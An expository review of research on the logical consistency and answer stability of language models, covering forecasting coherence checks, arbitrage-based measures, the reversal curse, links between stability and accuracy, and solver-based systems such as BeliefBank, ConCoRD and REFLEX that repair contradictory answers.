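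They then gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the leading OpenAI models of the time, 1,220 variants of 380 forecasting questions. They called a violation strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of negation pairs, against 52.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gap was much smaller for Bayes' rule, which requires that

$$P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A)$$

because both sides are the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4 strongly violated this rule on 58.8% of the question sets and GPT-3.5-turbo on 68.6%. Randomness wasn't the main cause of the inconsistencies, at least for reworded questions. Asking exactly the same question several times produced less than a fifth as many strong violations as rewording it.

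Fluri and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 more consistent by prompting it to write out the opposite question first and then answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each rise amounts to only about five question sets and could be due to chance. Still, there was no sign that reducing negation violations made the forecasts more coherent in general.

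Contradictions also appeared in simulated bail decisions. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, GPT-3.5-turbo denied bail given the original criminal record but approved it given a worse one. We can recognize this as an error without knowing the correct bail decision.

### Betting against an incoherent forecaster

Each of these checks had its own scale, so there was no principled way to add up the results. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used *arbitrage*, making a sure profit from inconsistent prices, as a common unit.

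One way to measure the size of a contradiction is to treat the model's credences as prices in a market. A trader can move the price of a claim from a to b. The trader then earns ln b − ln a if the claim turns out true and ln(1 − b) − ln(1 − a) if it turns out false. Either amount can be negative. The size of the contradiction is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee.

If the credences are 0.8 in p and 0.6 in not-p, as in the previous section, the trader's best move is to change them to 0.620 and 0.380.

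| | Profit on p | Profit on not-p | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If p is true | −0.255 | 0.439 | 0.184 |
| If p is false | 0.641 | −0.457 | 0.184 |

The trader makes 0.184 either way. For a credence a in p and b in not-p, the general formula is

$$V(a,b) = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

This is zero when the credences add up to 1. The trader's new prices are also a coherent correction of the old ones, close to the 0.6 and 0.4 that squared error gave for the same pair.

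The arbitrage profit is about 0.01 for credences of 0.5 and 0.6, and about 0.057 for credences of 0.89 and 0.01. It seems right that the second profit is larger, because the second pair implies both an 11% chance and a 1% chance of the same outcome, and those are very different forecasts. A simpler measure, how far the credences are from adding up to 1, would treat the two pairs as equivalent, since both miss by 0.1.

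Paleka and colleagues tested ten relations on eight models from 2024. They ran most of the models both with and without a prompt to reason first. The questions came from two forecasting sites and news articles, and all concerned events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o wrote the logically related questions, and another model call rejected those that did not fit the intended relation.

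OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of pairs from the forecasting sites and 52% of pairs from the news. It failed the conjunction check, which allows a range of credences, on 24% and 23%. Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 as a failure, so credences of 0.5 and 0.6 fail their test but would easily pass the earlier one. The higher negation rates therefore don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4, with its 10.9%.

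Once the outcomes were known, they compared consistency with accuracy, measured by the *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters with larger violations across all ten checks tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on the site questions and 0.49 on the news questions.

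A conditional rule predicted accuracy best. Under this rule, the credence in P, multiplied by the credence in Q if P happens, should equal the credence that both happen. Violations of it had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the Brier score, where lower scores are better. For violations of the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The negative correlation was on the news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

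These comparisons included at most 15 forecasters, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 before we can rule out chance by the usual standard. General ability may also explain why some models are both consistent and accurate. Error rates on a standard test of college subjects had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, a little lower than overall inconsistency did. The conditional check still looks promising as an early indicator of forecasting skill, but the case for the negation check is much weaker.

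### Making the forecasts coherent

The trader's prices are a coherent correction of the forecaster's, so the forecaster could announce them instead of its own. Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that does this. Given a question, it generates a related one, gets the model's credence in each, works out the trader's best prices and returns the new price for the original question. It can then apply the same adjustment to its own adjusted forecasts.

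Using GPT-4o-mini and the news questions, they got these results after four rounds:

| Relation used for the adjustment | Failures on that relation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 27% → 3% | 0.175 |
| Negation and rewording | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.202 |
| Related evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.173 |

"Related evidence" means that the credence in P should be the average of the credence in P if some other event happens and the credence in P if it doesn't, weighted by how likely each case is.

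Enforcing negation made the forecasts much more consistent on negation but less accurate. It also made other contradictions worse, with failures on the conjunction check rising from 20% to 65%. Enforcing agreement across rewordings improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because it averages several attempts at the same question. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the gains in accuracy were not reliable, which seems fair because the differences were about 0.01 and came from one small model.

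This is consistent with the dominance theorem, which concerns the combined error for p and not-p, while the Brier score here covers only the original question. If a model forecasts badly when asked whether an event will *not* happen, averaging in that answer can make a good forecast for the original question worse. The total error still falls, because the forecast for the negated question improves by more. The results suggest that GPT-4o-mini had this problem.

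A forecaster can also satisfy some constraints trivially, since answering 50% to every question passes the negation, rewording and related-evidence checks perfectly. Paleka and colleagues expect that it would be hard to satisfy many different checks at once without a coherent picture of the world, but they couldn't afford to test this properly. Adjusting a forecast on all ten relations takes 49 model calls, and they estimated that four nested rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

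### The reversal curse

Sometimes a model fails a logical test because it cannot retrieve a fact, not because it has learned two incompatible claims. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues drew attention to the *reversal curse*, in which a model learns a fact in one direction but cannot produce it in the other. For example, a model might name someone's mother but be unable to name that woman's child. Replying that it doesn't know is consistent with its first answer, whereas denying that she is that person's mother would contradict it.

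*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that ordinary training produces this failure in a simplified model. The model stores forward facts in one block of weights and would have to store reversed facts in another. Training on forward facts alone leaves the second block at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores no higher than the wrong ones.

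Later work found ways around the problem. *RECALL* (2025) reports that repeated passages in training text can work like links that let a model get from later words back to earlier ones. Other researchers changed the training so that models also learn to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that this approach worked only if the training explicitly made the model predict the entity that normally comes first. Even then, the model seemed to store two separate entries rather than a single fact that it could use in both directions. If so, correcting one entry might leave the other unchanged and create a contradiction.

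### False alarms

A reversal test can also rely on an invalid inference. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". "Mozart is a composer" is true, but a model that names Bach when asked for a composer has made no mistake.

Negated questions can be ambiguous, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has contradicted itself. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, gives an example of inconsistency in which Llama-2 70B answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?" But English speakers often ask the second question to invite agreement, and "yes" can mean that an albatross is an organism, so the two answers may not conflict. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) discusses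 this effect and connects it with sycophancy, since a question like "Is it not correct that...?" can encourage a model to agree with the questioner. Its main remedy is to ask "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?", which are less loaded.

Everyday "or" and "some" also differ from their logical versions. People often take "p or q" to mean one but not both, so the Baikal test asked whether "at least one" of the claims was true. If every passenger survived a crash, it follows logically that some passengers survived, but many people would reject "some survived" as misleading. A model that also rejected it would fail an implication check for using "some" as those people do. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* argues that logically sound conclusions differ systematically from the inferences people normally make, so a logical checker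 can also pass claims that mislead readers.

Two answers may differ because they are about different things. A model could correctly give the depth of Lake Baikal as about 1,640 metres in one conversation and about 740 metres in another, if the first figure is the maximum depth and the second is the average. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two claims within a single response as a contradiction only if they concern the same object, time, conditions and way of measuring, they cannot both be true, and the model has not withdrawn either. Most of these conditions apply equally well to answers from separate conversations.

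As models improve, a larger share of the alarms are false. Suppose 1% of the pairs in a test have a faulty constraint, and the test flags a model on all of them even though its answers are right. If the model really contradicts itself on 20% of the other pairs, only about one alarm in 21 is false. If it contradicts itself on 0.1% of them, about ten in 11 are false. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand but admit that they may have missed some bad ones. They expect that as real contradictions get rarer, researchers will have to accept looser constraints to find any, and then have people or trustworthy models examine each alarm.

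## Comparisons across models: whether consistent models are more accurate

Answer stability is much easier to test than logical consistency because the test doesn't require writing logically related claims. If stable models were reliably more accurate, people could compare models' accuracy without an answer key.

### Rewording the same question

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, measured stability and accuracy in 34 models. They took about 53,000 four-option multiple-choice questions from six standard tests and had GPT-4o mini reword each question five times. They counted a model as stable on a question if it picked the same option for all six versions. On average, models were stable on 70% to 85% of questions.

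Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, stability and accuracy had a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models the correlation was −0.51, so the more stable ones tended to be less accurate. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat their answers because they barely understand the questions, but acknowledge that this does not explain why the most stable ones are wrong most often.

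Much of the negative correlation could come from six models whose answers may be stable but inaccurate. These six, out of 25 or so small models, have almost identical accuracy scores on every test, such as 22% on the first, 25% on the second and 23% on the third. We would expect this if all six picked the same option number on every question. Such a model would be perfectly stable and right about a quarter of the time. The correlation uses one data point per model and test, so these six models would contribute 36 points with very high stability and very low accuracy.

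The positive correlation among larger models is partly a matter of arithmetic. Each question has only one right answer, so a model that is nearly always right must also be fairly stable. If a model's error rate is e across n wordings of each question, then at most a share ne of the questions can have received a wrong answer, and the model must have given the same, correct answer to every wording of the rest:

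$$\text{stability} \;\ge\; 1 - ne$$

A model tested on six wordings with an error rate of 5% must have a stability of at least 70%. As with contradictions, high stability does not guarantee a minimum accuracy, so the correlation of 0.79 may mean only that accurate models are stable.

On a multiple-choice test, a model can also easily give consistent answers by chance. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, avoided this by asking 13 models questions without answer options. Two of their tests covered facts and two covered mathematics. They switched off random sampling and discarded rewordings that seemed to change a question's meaning. People checked about 1,250 of the remaining question pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% had exactly the same meaning.

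Faghih and colleagues compared six versions of Qwen 3, an open model family, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The larger versions were more accurate and more stable, and letting a model reason at length before answering improved both accuracy and stability. By contrast, Lunardi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning typically raised accuracy by less than 3% and lowered stability by about 7%, though most of their models were not built for long reasoning.

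Scale and reasoning did not remove the instability. The largest Qwen 3 model got 94% of a set of school maths problems right in their original wording, but it was right for some wordings and wrong for others on about 16% of the problems. GPT-4.1 did about the same.

Average accuracy can stay the same despite these changes. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 got 16.9% of the original questions right. Its accuracy was still 16.9% when Faghih and colleagues took the most common grade across all wordings of each question. But that grade differed from the original one on 23% of the questions, with as many answers changing from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

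A model can also be stable because it refuses to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the two most stable models were Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B. Their grades varied on 4% and 5% of questions when the questions were reworded. Both declined to answer more than 95% of the questions in a sample, and neither got more than 1% of the full set right. GPT-4.1 got 38% right, and its grades varied on 30% of questions. The grades were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so a model that gave two different wrong answers to a question still counted as stable on that question.

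### The same wrong answer every time

Models of every size make consistent errors. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested five models that a clinic could run on an ordinary computer. Each model answered 200 questions from each of three medical tests in five prompt styles, including formal language, plain language and an instruction to answer as a practising physician.

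Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, was the most stable but the least accurate. Depending on the test, an average of 85% to 89% of its five answers to a question agreed, but it got 33% to 44% of the questions right. On 77 of the 200 questions based on the US medical licensing exam, it gave the same wrong answer in all five styles. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, was less stable, at 77% to 81%, but got 49% to 65% of the questions right.

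Hariprasad limited responses to ten tokens (fragments of words), so the models could not reason before answering, and they might have done better with a higher limit. The scoring also counts an unusable response as an answer, so a model that failed to pick an option in any of the five styles would get a perfect consistency score. This is a problem for one of the five models, Meditron-7B, which gave no valid answer 99% of the time on one test.

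Repeated errors may be more serious for *agents*, models that carry out a task through a series of actions. In Mehta (2026), *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, the agents could search a collection of documents, open one, or give a final answer. Four models attempted each of 200 questions ten times. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten attempts used at most two different sequences of actions.

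On the 36 hardest questions, the automatic grader marked 52 of the 61 consistent results wrong. Mehta attributes about 30% of those 52 to the grading, which rejected "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". That leaves about 36 real errors. The choice of questions also raised the error rate, because a question counted as hard only if the models' average score on it was below 40%. Agents do sometimes repeat the same mistake, but under a more forgiving grading rule, consistent results on hard questions were still 9 to 16 percentage points more accurate than inconsistent ones.

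Stronger models make consistent errors too. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer four sets of finance questions. Three sets came from multiple-choice professional exams, and the fourth required calculations from financial tables. The researchers varied each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, translating the question or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind. They scored how well the answers agreed and called a set of answers consistent if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

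| | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, an inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. They emphasize that 60% of the wrong answers were consistent, but that share is low given that 90% of all the answers were consistent. If consistency were unrelated to accuracy, about 90% of the wrong answers would have been consistent too.

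They also argue that the consistent errors aren't borderline cases. When they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, the share of all answers that were both consistent and wrong fell only from 7.2% to 5.05%. But this follows largely from their scoring formula for multiple-choice questions, which is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\ln n}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here n is the number of answers compared and pᵢ is the share of them that chose option i. With one original question and three variants, n is 4. If all four answers agree, the score is 1. If one differs, H is about 0.56 and the score drops to 0.59. No score between 0.59 and 1 is possible, so raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 can't affect the multiple-choice questions.

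The same applies to their finding that 77.7% of the consistent errors (942 of 1,213) repeated an identical answer in every variant, which they interpret as evidence of a stable failure. Exactly 942 of the consistent errors came from the multiple-choice exams, where a score of 0.8 already requires identical answers. The figure therefore seems to reflect the mix of question types in the study, and is weak evidence about what causes the errors.

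### The consistency dilemma

Many automated systems have a model check its own work. For example, a coding agent may review its own changes to a program. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) asks whether models apply a concept the same way when they produce something and when they judge it. This differs from both answer stability and logical consistency because the model's second answer judges its first.

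Mancoridis and Hitzig took questions from five benchmarks and had each model name the concept behind each question, such as Bayes' rule or a heart attack. The model then generated something that relied on the concept, and a second prompt had the same model evaluate it. In one test, the model wrote an invalid example of the concept, and the researchers then asked it whether the example was invalid. In another, it gave a right answer with a deliberately wrong explanation, and they asked it whether the explanation was wrong. They ran twelve such tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts.

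A coin toss would agree with the first step half the time on a yes/no test, so they adjusted each agreement rate C for the rate p expected by chance:

$$C_{\text{adj}} = \frac{C - p}{1 - p}$$

A score of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement of 83% on a yes/no test, for example, becomes 0.66.

They then compared these scores with a collection of 215 physician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems made in conversations with patients. In one case, a patient with known heart disease reported chest tightness and asked whether it was really anxiety. The model mostly discussed anxiety and said to seek emergency care only if certain warning signs appeared. The data record whether each model repeats each mistake in a similar situation.

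For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, let Y be the share of the relevant mistakes that the model repeats, A its accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions about the concept, and C its adjusted consistency score. Mancoridis and Hitzig fitted the equation

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 A + \beta_2 C)}}$$

and estimated β₂ at 1.116. More consistent models repeated more mistakes, even after the equation allowed for their exam accuracy. An increase in C of 0.21, which is one standard deviation, multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.26. A model that repeated 50% of the mistakes would then repeat about 56%. Higher exam accuracy had the opposite association, with β₁ at −1.732.

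They call this the consistency dilemma, because a more consistent model is easier to use in an automated system but seems more likely to make dangerous mistakes. If this pattern is real, it would be a serious problem for anyone who selects models by consistency, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

The estimate uses 440 pairs of a model and a concept, but these come from ten models at most. The paper's appendix lists ten models in one place but reports in another that Gemini 3 Pro, one of the original ten, dropped out. Nine seems more likely, since nine models and 49 concepts would make 441 pairs. The p-value is below one in a million if we allow only for correlation between pairs that share a concept. It rises to 0.036 with two-way clustering, which also allows for correlation between pairs from the same model. This method tends to understate uncertainty when there are so few models,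 so even 0.036 is probably too low.

The association was also no longer statistically significant within models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig gave each model its own baseline, β₂ fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66), so knowing which concepts a model was most consistent on didn't help predict where it would make mistakes. If consistency caused the mistakes, we would expect some sign of this within models. A modest effect could have been missed because the data are noisy, with half of the pairs resting on the equivalent of fewer than two mistakes. But the main result depends on comparing nine or ten models that also differ in developer, size and training, any of which could affect both consistency and mistakes.

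The result depends far more on one of the twelve tests than on any other. In this test, the model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to say whether the reasoning is incomplete. Without this test, β₂ falls from 1.116 to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Mancoridis and Hitzig suggest that the test resembles a common medical failure, in which a model gives broadly sensible advice but omits a crucial warning.

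This explanation seems to predict the opposite of what the study found. A model that approves its own incomplete reasoning counts as inconsistent on this test, so if such models also tended to leave out warnings, the inconsistent models would make more mistakes. A different explanation is that some models have difficulty giving an incomplete explanation on purpose. If a model gives a full explanation anyway and then correctly says that nothing is missing, the test marks it as inconsistent. A model this thorough might also be less likely to leave out a warning to a patient.

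A habit of saying yes could also produce the result. In all ten yes/no tests, "yes" is the consistent answer, so a model that says yes to everything would get a perfect score. The adjustment for chance does not fix this, because it assumes that a guessing model says yes and no equally often. A very agreeable model might also go along with a patient who suggests that chest tightness is only anxiety. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they need to do more to separate this habit from consistency. One way would be to reverse half the questions so that the consistent answer is no, such as by asking whether an example the model wrote as valid is *invalid*.

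Finally, the study is observational, and the mistakes it examines were selected in a way that may not reflect how often models go wrong in practice. The dilemma is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing on many more models. A simpler worry about self-review, which doesn't depend on these statistics, is that a model that approves everything it writes will agree with itself perfectly and never catch an error.

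### Disagreement as a warning

Consistency is more useful for deciding which answers to doubt than which model to trust. In the finance study, keeping only the consistent answers would retain 90% of all answers and reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

Mehta's agents show a larger gain but left more questions unanswered. When Llama 3.1 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 answered only if three attempts produced the same answer, their accuracy rose to about 88%, from between 74% and 82%, but they answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

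Taking the majority answer from three attempts, without abstaining, improved accuracy by at most 2 points. Mehta explains that an early wrong action often commits an agent to the wrong path, so the same errors recur across attempts and can win the vote. Training a model on its own majority answers would have the same problem. Abstaining works better because it doesn't require the right answer to win the vote.

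Some of this warning reflects how hard the questions are. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy weakened for GPT-5 and Llama and disappeared for Claude. This matters for explaining why agents fail, but it matters less to a user, who usually doesn't know in advance which questions are hard. Disagreement was also a better guide than the models' stated confidence. For three models, Mehta compared questions the model got wrong with questions it got right, one pair at a time. Disagreement was higher on the wrong one 65% to 74% of the time, while stated confidence was lower on it only 48% to 55% of the time, about as good as guessing.

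Disagreement between a model's samples can't reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports that detectors based on consistency did worse than chance on such errors. This is almost inevitable, because the detectors find no disagreement when the model repeats an error but find some among right answers, so they rank the right answers as more suspicious.

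Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. On 4,264 items that both models answered, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 consistent errors. Zhang and colleagues estimate that there would have been about 45 if the models failed independently. Some of the overlap must come from questions that are hard for any model, but whatever the cause, comparing the two models' answers would not reveal these errors.

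The share of errors that the filter misses also varies a lot between models. In Mehta's experiment, 61% of Claude's errors were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's, even though Claude was the more accurate model. So an operator can't assume that a filter that works for one model will work for another. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing the filter on a small labelled sample first, to see how many errors it misses. This is sensible, but it means that a method meant to work without an answer key needs one for part of the data.

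## Experiments that repair contradictory answers after they are produced

Withholding both contradictory answers removes an error but discards a correct answer. Several research groups have tried to keep the correct answer by using a separate program to identify the wrong one and reverse it.

### Finding the cheapest repair

Researchers first ask the model a batch of yes/no questions and record its confidence in each answer. They then add constraints, such as "birds lay eggs", and give each one a weight. Finally, a program called a *weighted MaxSAT solver* looks for the combination of answers with the lowest total cost:

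$$\text{cost} = \sum_{\text{changed answers}} \text{confidence} \;+ \sum_{\text{violated constraints}} \text{weight}$$

Suppose a model says that an albatross is a bird, with confidence 0.6, and that it does not lay eggs, with confidence 0.9. Albatrosses are birds and do lay eggs, so the first answer is right and the second is wrong. If the rule that birds lay eggs has a weight of 1, the solver has four options:

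| Is it a bird? | Does it lay eggs? | Cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1.0 (violates the rule) | 1 |
| No | No | 0.6 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 2 |
| No | Yes | 1.5 | 1 |

Suppose a model answers that an albatross is a bird but that it does not lay eggs, and is more confident in the second answer. Changing the less confident answer means denying that the albatross is a bird, which makes both answers wrong. If we swap the two confidences, the second answer changes instead, and both are right. Repair therefore helps only if the model tends to be less confident in its wrong answers than in the right answers they conflict with.

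Additional answers can lead the solver to the right repair. Suppose the model also says, with confidence 0.8, that an albatross is a seabird, and we add the rule that seabirds are birds, again with a weight of 1. To deny that the albatross is a bird, the solver must now either deny that it is a seabird too, for a total penalty of 1.4, or violate the new rule, for a total of 1.6. The penalty for changing the answer about eggs is still 0.9, so the solver changes that answer, and all three answers are right. These systems rely on true answers having more of this kind of support than errors do.

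### BeliefBank: rules written by hand

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, tested this kind of repair on Macaw, a question-answering model. They asked it about 12,525 simple statements concerning 85 animals and plants, and used 2,612 logical constraints between statements, drawn mostly by hand from a database of common knowledge. Some constraints were implications, such as that if something is a dog, it has a tail. Others ruled out belonging to two categories at once, such as dog and bird.

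The system stored Macaw's answers and ran the solver over all of them after each 10% of the questions. Kassner and colleagues also tested re-asking with context, which put three stored answers before each new question. For example, Macaw wrongly said that swallows have gills, but gave the right answer when the prompt included its earlier statement that a swallow is not a fish.

Accuracy was measured with F1 because most of the statements were false. F1 combines the share of Yes answers that are right with the share of true statements that the model accepts. Consistency was the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied.

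| | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With relevant stored answers as context | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

These are large gains, but the test favoured the method in two ways. First, nearly all of Macaw's mistakes were wrong Yes answers. It answered Yes to about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of its Yes answers were right, and it also answered Yes to the claim that a poodle is a bathroom. When a Yes clashed with a No, the Yes was therefore usually the one to doubt. The albatross example shows a wrong No, which Macaw rarely gave.

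Second, Kassner and colleagues labelled only some of the statements by hand and inferred the other labels from the constraints. The solver enforced those same constraints, which probably inflates the measured improvement in accuracy.

The solver made some sensible repairs. Macaw classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate, and the solver dropped "vertebrate" because dropping "plant" would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree. But the solver also changed the correct answer that a rat is not a cat. Rats have tails and, according to Macaw, catch mice, and several weak rules for inferring "cat" from such traits together outweighed a strong rule against a rat being a cat. Asking Macaw again could also spread errors. After it had wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal, having that answer in its context led it to answer that a poodle is not a dog.

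### ConCoRD: rules estimated by a second model

Nobody can write constraints by hand for every subject people ask about. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) instead used an *inference model*, a classifier that predicts whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The paper's system, ConCoRD, can also choose among several candidate answers to an open question. In the paper's example, a model's top answer is Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The inference model detects a contradiction, and the solver switches the answer for Afghanistan to the model's second choice, Kabul.

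ConCoRD represents the problem as a *factor graph*, which scores each combination of answers by multiplying many small terms. Accepting an answer to which the model gives probability p multiplies the score by p/(1 − p). Violating a relation in which the inference model has confidence q multiplies it by 1 − q. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of costs, which a MaxSAT solver can handle:

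$$\text{cost of changing an answer} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad \text{cost of violating a relation} = -\ln(1-q)$$

This choice of scale can change which answers are kept. In the albatross example, the confidences of 0.8 in "seabird", 0.6 in "bird" and 0.9 in "does not lay eggs" become penalties of 1.39, 0.41 and 2.20 for changing those answers. If the inference model is 95% confident in both rules, the penalty for violating either is 3.00. Rejecting both "seabird" and "bird" now has a total penalty of 1.79, which is less than the 2.20 for changing the answer about eggs, so all three answers end up wrong. The same confidences gave three right answers on the plain scale. Logarithms make sense if the model's confidences are accurate, but they let one overconfident wrong answer outweigh several correct answers held with less confidence.

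Mitchell and colleagues noticed a related problem. The solver could reject a true statement because a few of its many consequences looked false. They gave extra credit for accepting a statement and its consequence together, which improved the results throughout.

On the BeliefBank statements, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the same-sized Macaw model from 83.1 to 91.4 and its consistency from 83.5 to 92.0. A larger Macaw, with 3 billion parameters, improved by similar amounts. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced the estimated relations with the hand-written constraints, the smaller model's consistency was slightly higher, at 93.4, but its F1 was clearly lower, at 86.2.

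Macaw alone scored 69.3 in the first study and 83.1 in the second, on nearly the same statements, presumably because the researchers asked the questions differently. Adding the hand-written rules raised both scores to about 86. Better questions alone might therefore have produced much of BeliefBank's gain.

ConCoRD helped less on a harder task, answering groups of related questions about a picture. One model's accuracy rose from 65.6% to 70.6%, and a stronger model's rose from 78.4% to 80.4%. ConCoRD chose between each model's top two answers, and always choosing the better one would have given 82.4% and 88.2%. It therefore achieved about 30% of the possible improvement for the first model and about 20% for the second.

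### REFLEX: rules from the model itself

The third system, REFLEX, took both the answers and the rules from a single model. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built it on Entailer, an 11-billion-parameter model that can generate explanations for its answers.

For each possible answer to a multiple-choice question, REFLEX prompts the model for premises that would imply it. In one example, the question is whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth, and the model rates both answers as true, with higher confidence in the spider. For the giraffe, the model generates the premises "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal". REFLEX then checks whether the model rates each premise as true, and whether it rates the inference from the premises to the answer as valid, before prompting for further premises that would imply the first ones.

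It also adds the negation of each statement and a constraint that exactly one of the two should be true. Another constraint requires at least one answer to the question to be true and discourages more than one. The resulting *belief graph* contains over 350 nodes per question on average. A solver then finds the repair with the lowest total penalty, which in this example rejects the spider answer.

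| Test | Questions | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% → 96.1% | 79.4% → 79.9% |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2% → 95.9% | 74.0% → 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% → 96.6% | 80.2% → 80.0% |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but accuracy changed by only about two questions on the first test, five on the second and two on the third. The rise in consistency mostly shows that the solver works, because the score covers the same kinds of rules that the solver was trying to satisfy.

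REFLEX's accuracy probably stayed flat because it had no outside source of knowledge, whereas BeliefBank used rules that people had selected and ConCoRD used a separately trained inference model. REFLEX could only spread Entailer's confident false beliefs. For example, one question asked which kind of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. Entailer assigned high confidence to the claims that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs can always provide fresh water, so the solver overturned its correct belief that river deltas can't. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three systems tested on very different questions, but it fits Kassner and colleagues' analysis of 50 of REFLEX's wrong answers. About 30% involved false beliefs that the solver failed to correct, and in another 30% the graph lacked an important rule. For instance, REFLEX answered that a person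 cannot survive the loss of a lung, because the graph contained nothing about living with the other one.

Kassner and colleagues see explanation as the main benefit, since a user can read the chain of beliefs that supports each answer. They didn't test this on users. The chain shows how the whole system reached its answer, but it can be consistent and still false, as in the river delta example.

### Exceptions, missed conflicts and extra queries

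Most everyday rules have exceptions, and a solver can account for them only through the weights. Suppose a model correctly says that a penguin is a bird, with confidence 0.95, and that it can't fly, with confidence 0.7. If the rule "birds can fly" has a weight of 0.8, the solver will change the answer with the lowest weight and conclude that the penguin can fly. Lowering the rule's weight to 0.6 would preserve the correct answer about penguins, but it would also preserve an equally confident mistake that sparrows can't fly. BeliefBank used a single weight for all its forward implications, so it couldn't give "birds can fly" a lower weight than "birds lay eggs".

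Rules that a model generates can be worse. Entailer once generated an argument that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour, because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement.

Checking answers in pairs, as ConCoRD does, also misses some contradictions. Any two of the claims "Ann is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Carol" and "Carol is taller than Ann" can be true together, but all three can't. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* addresses such cases by using a language model to judge whether whole groups of claims are consistent. Its method, QXR, narrows an inconsistent group down to a smallest set of claims that conflict, then deletes as few claims as it can to break every conflict it has found. QXR kept substantially more valid claims than asking a model to judge the whole collection at once. But it tries to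 keep as many claims as possible without weighing how likely each one is to be true, so in the height example it would treat deleting any of the three claims as an equally good repair.

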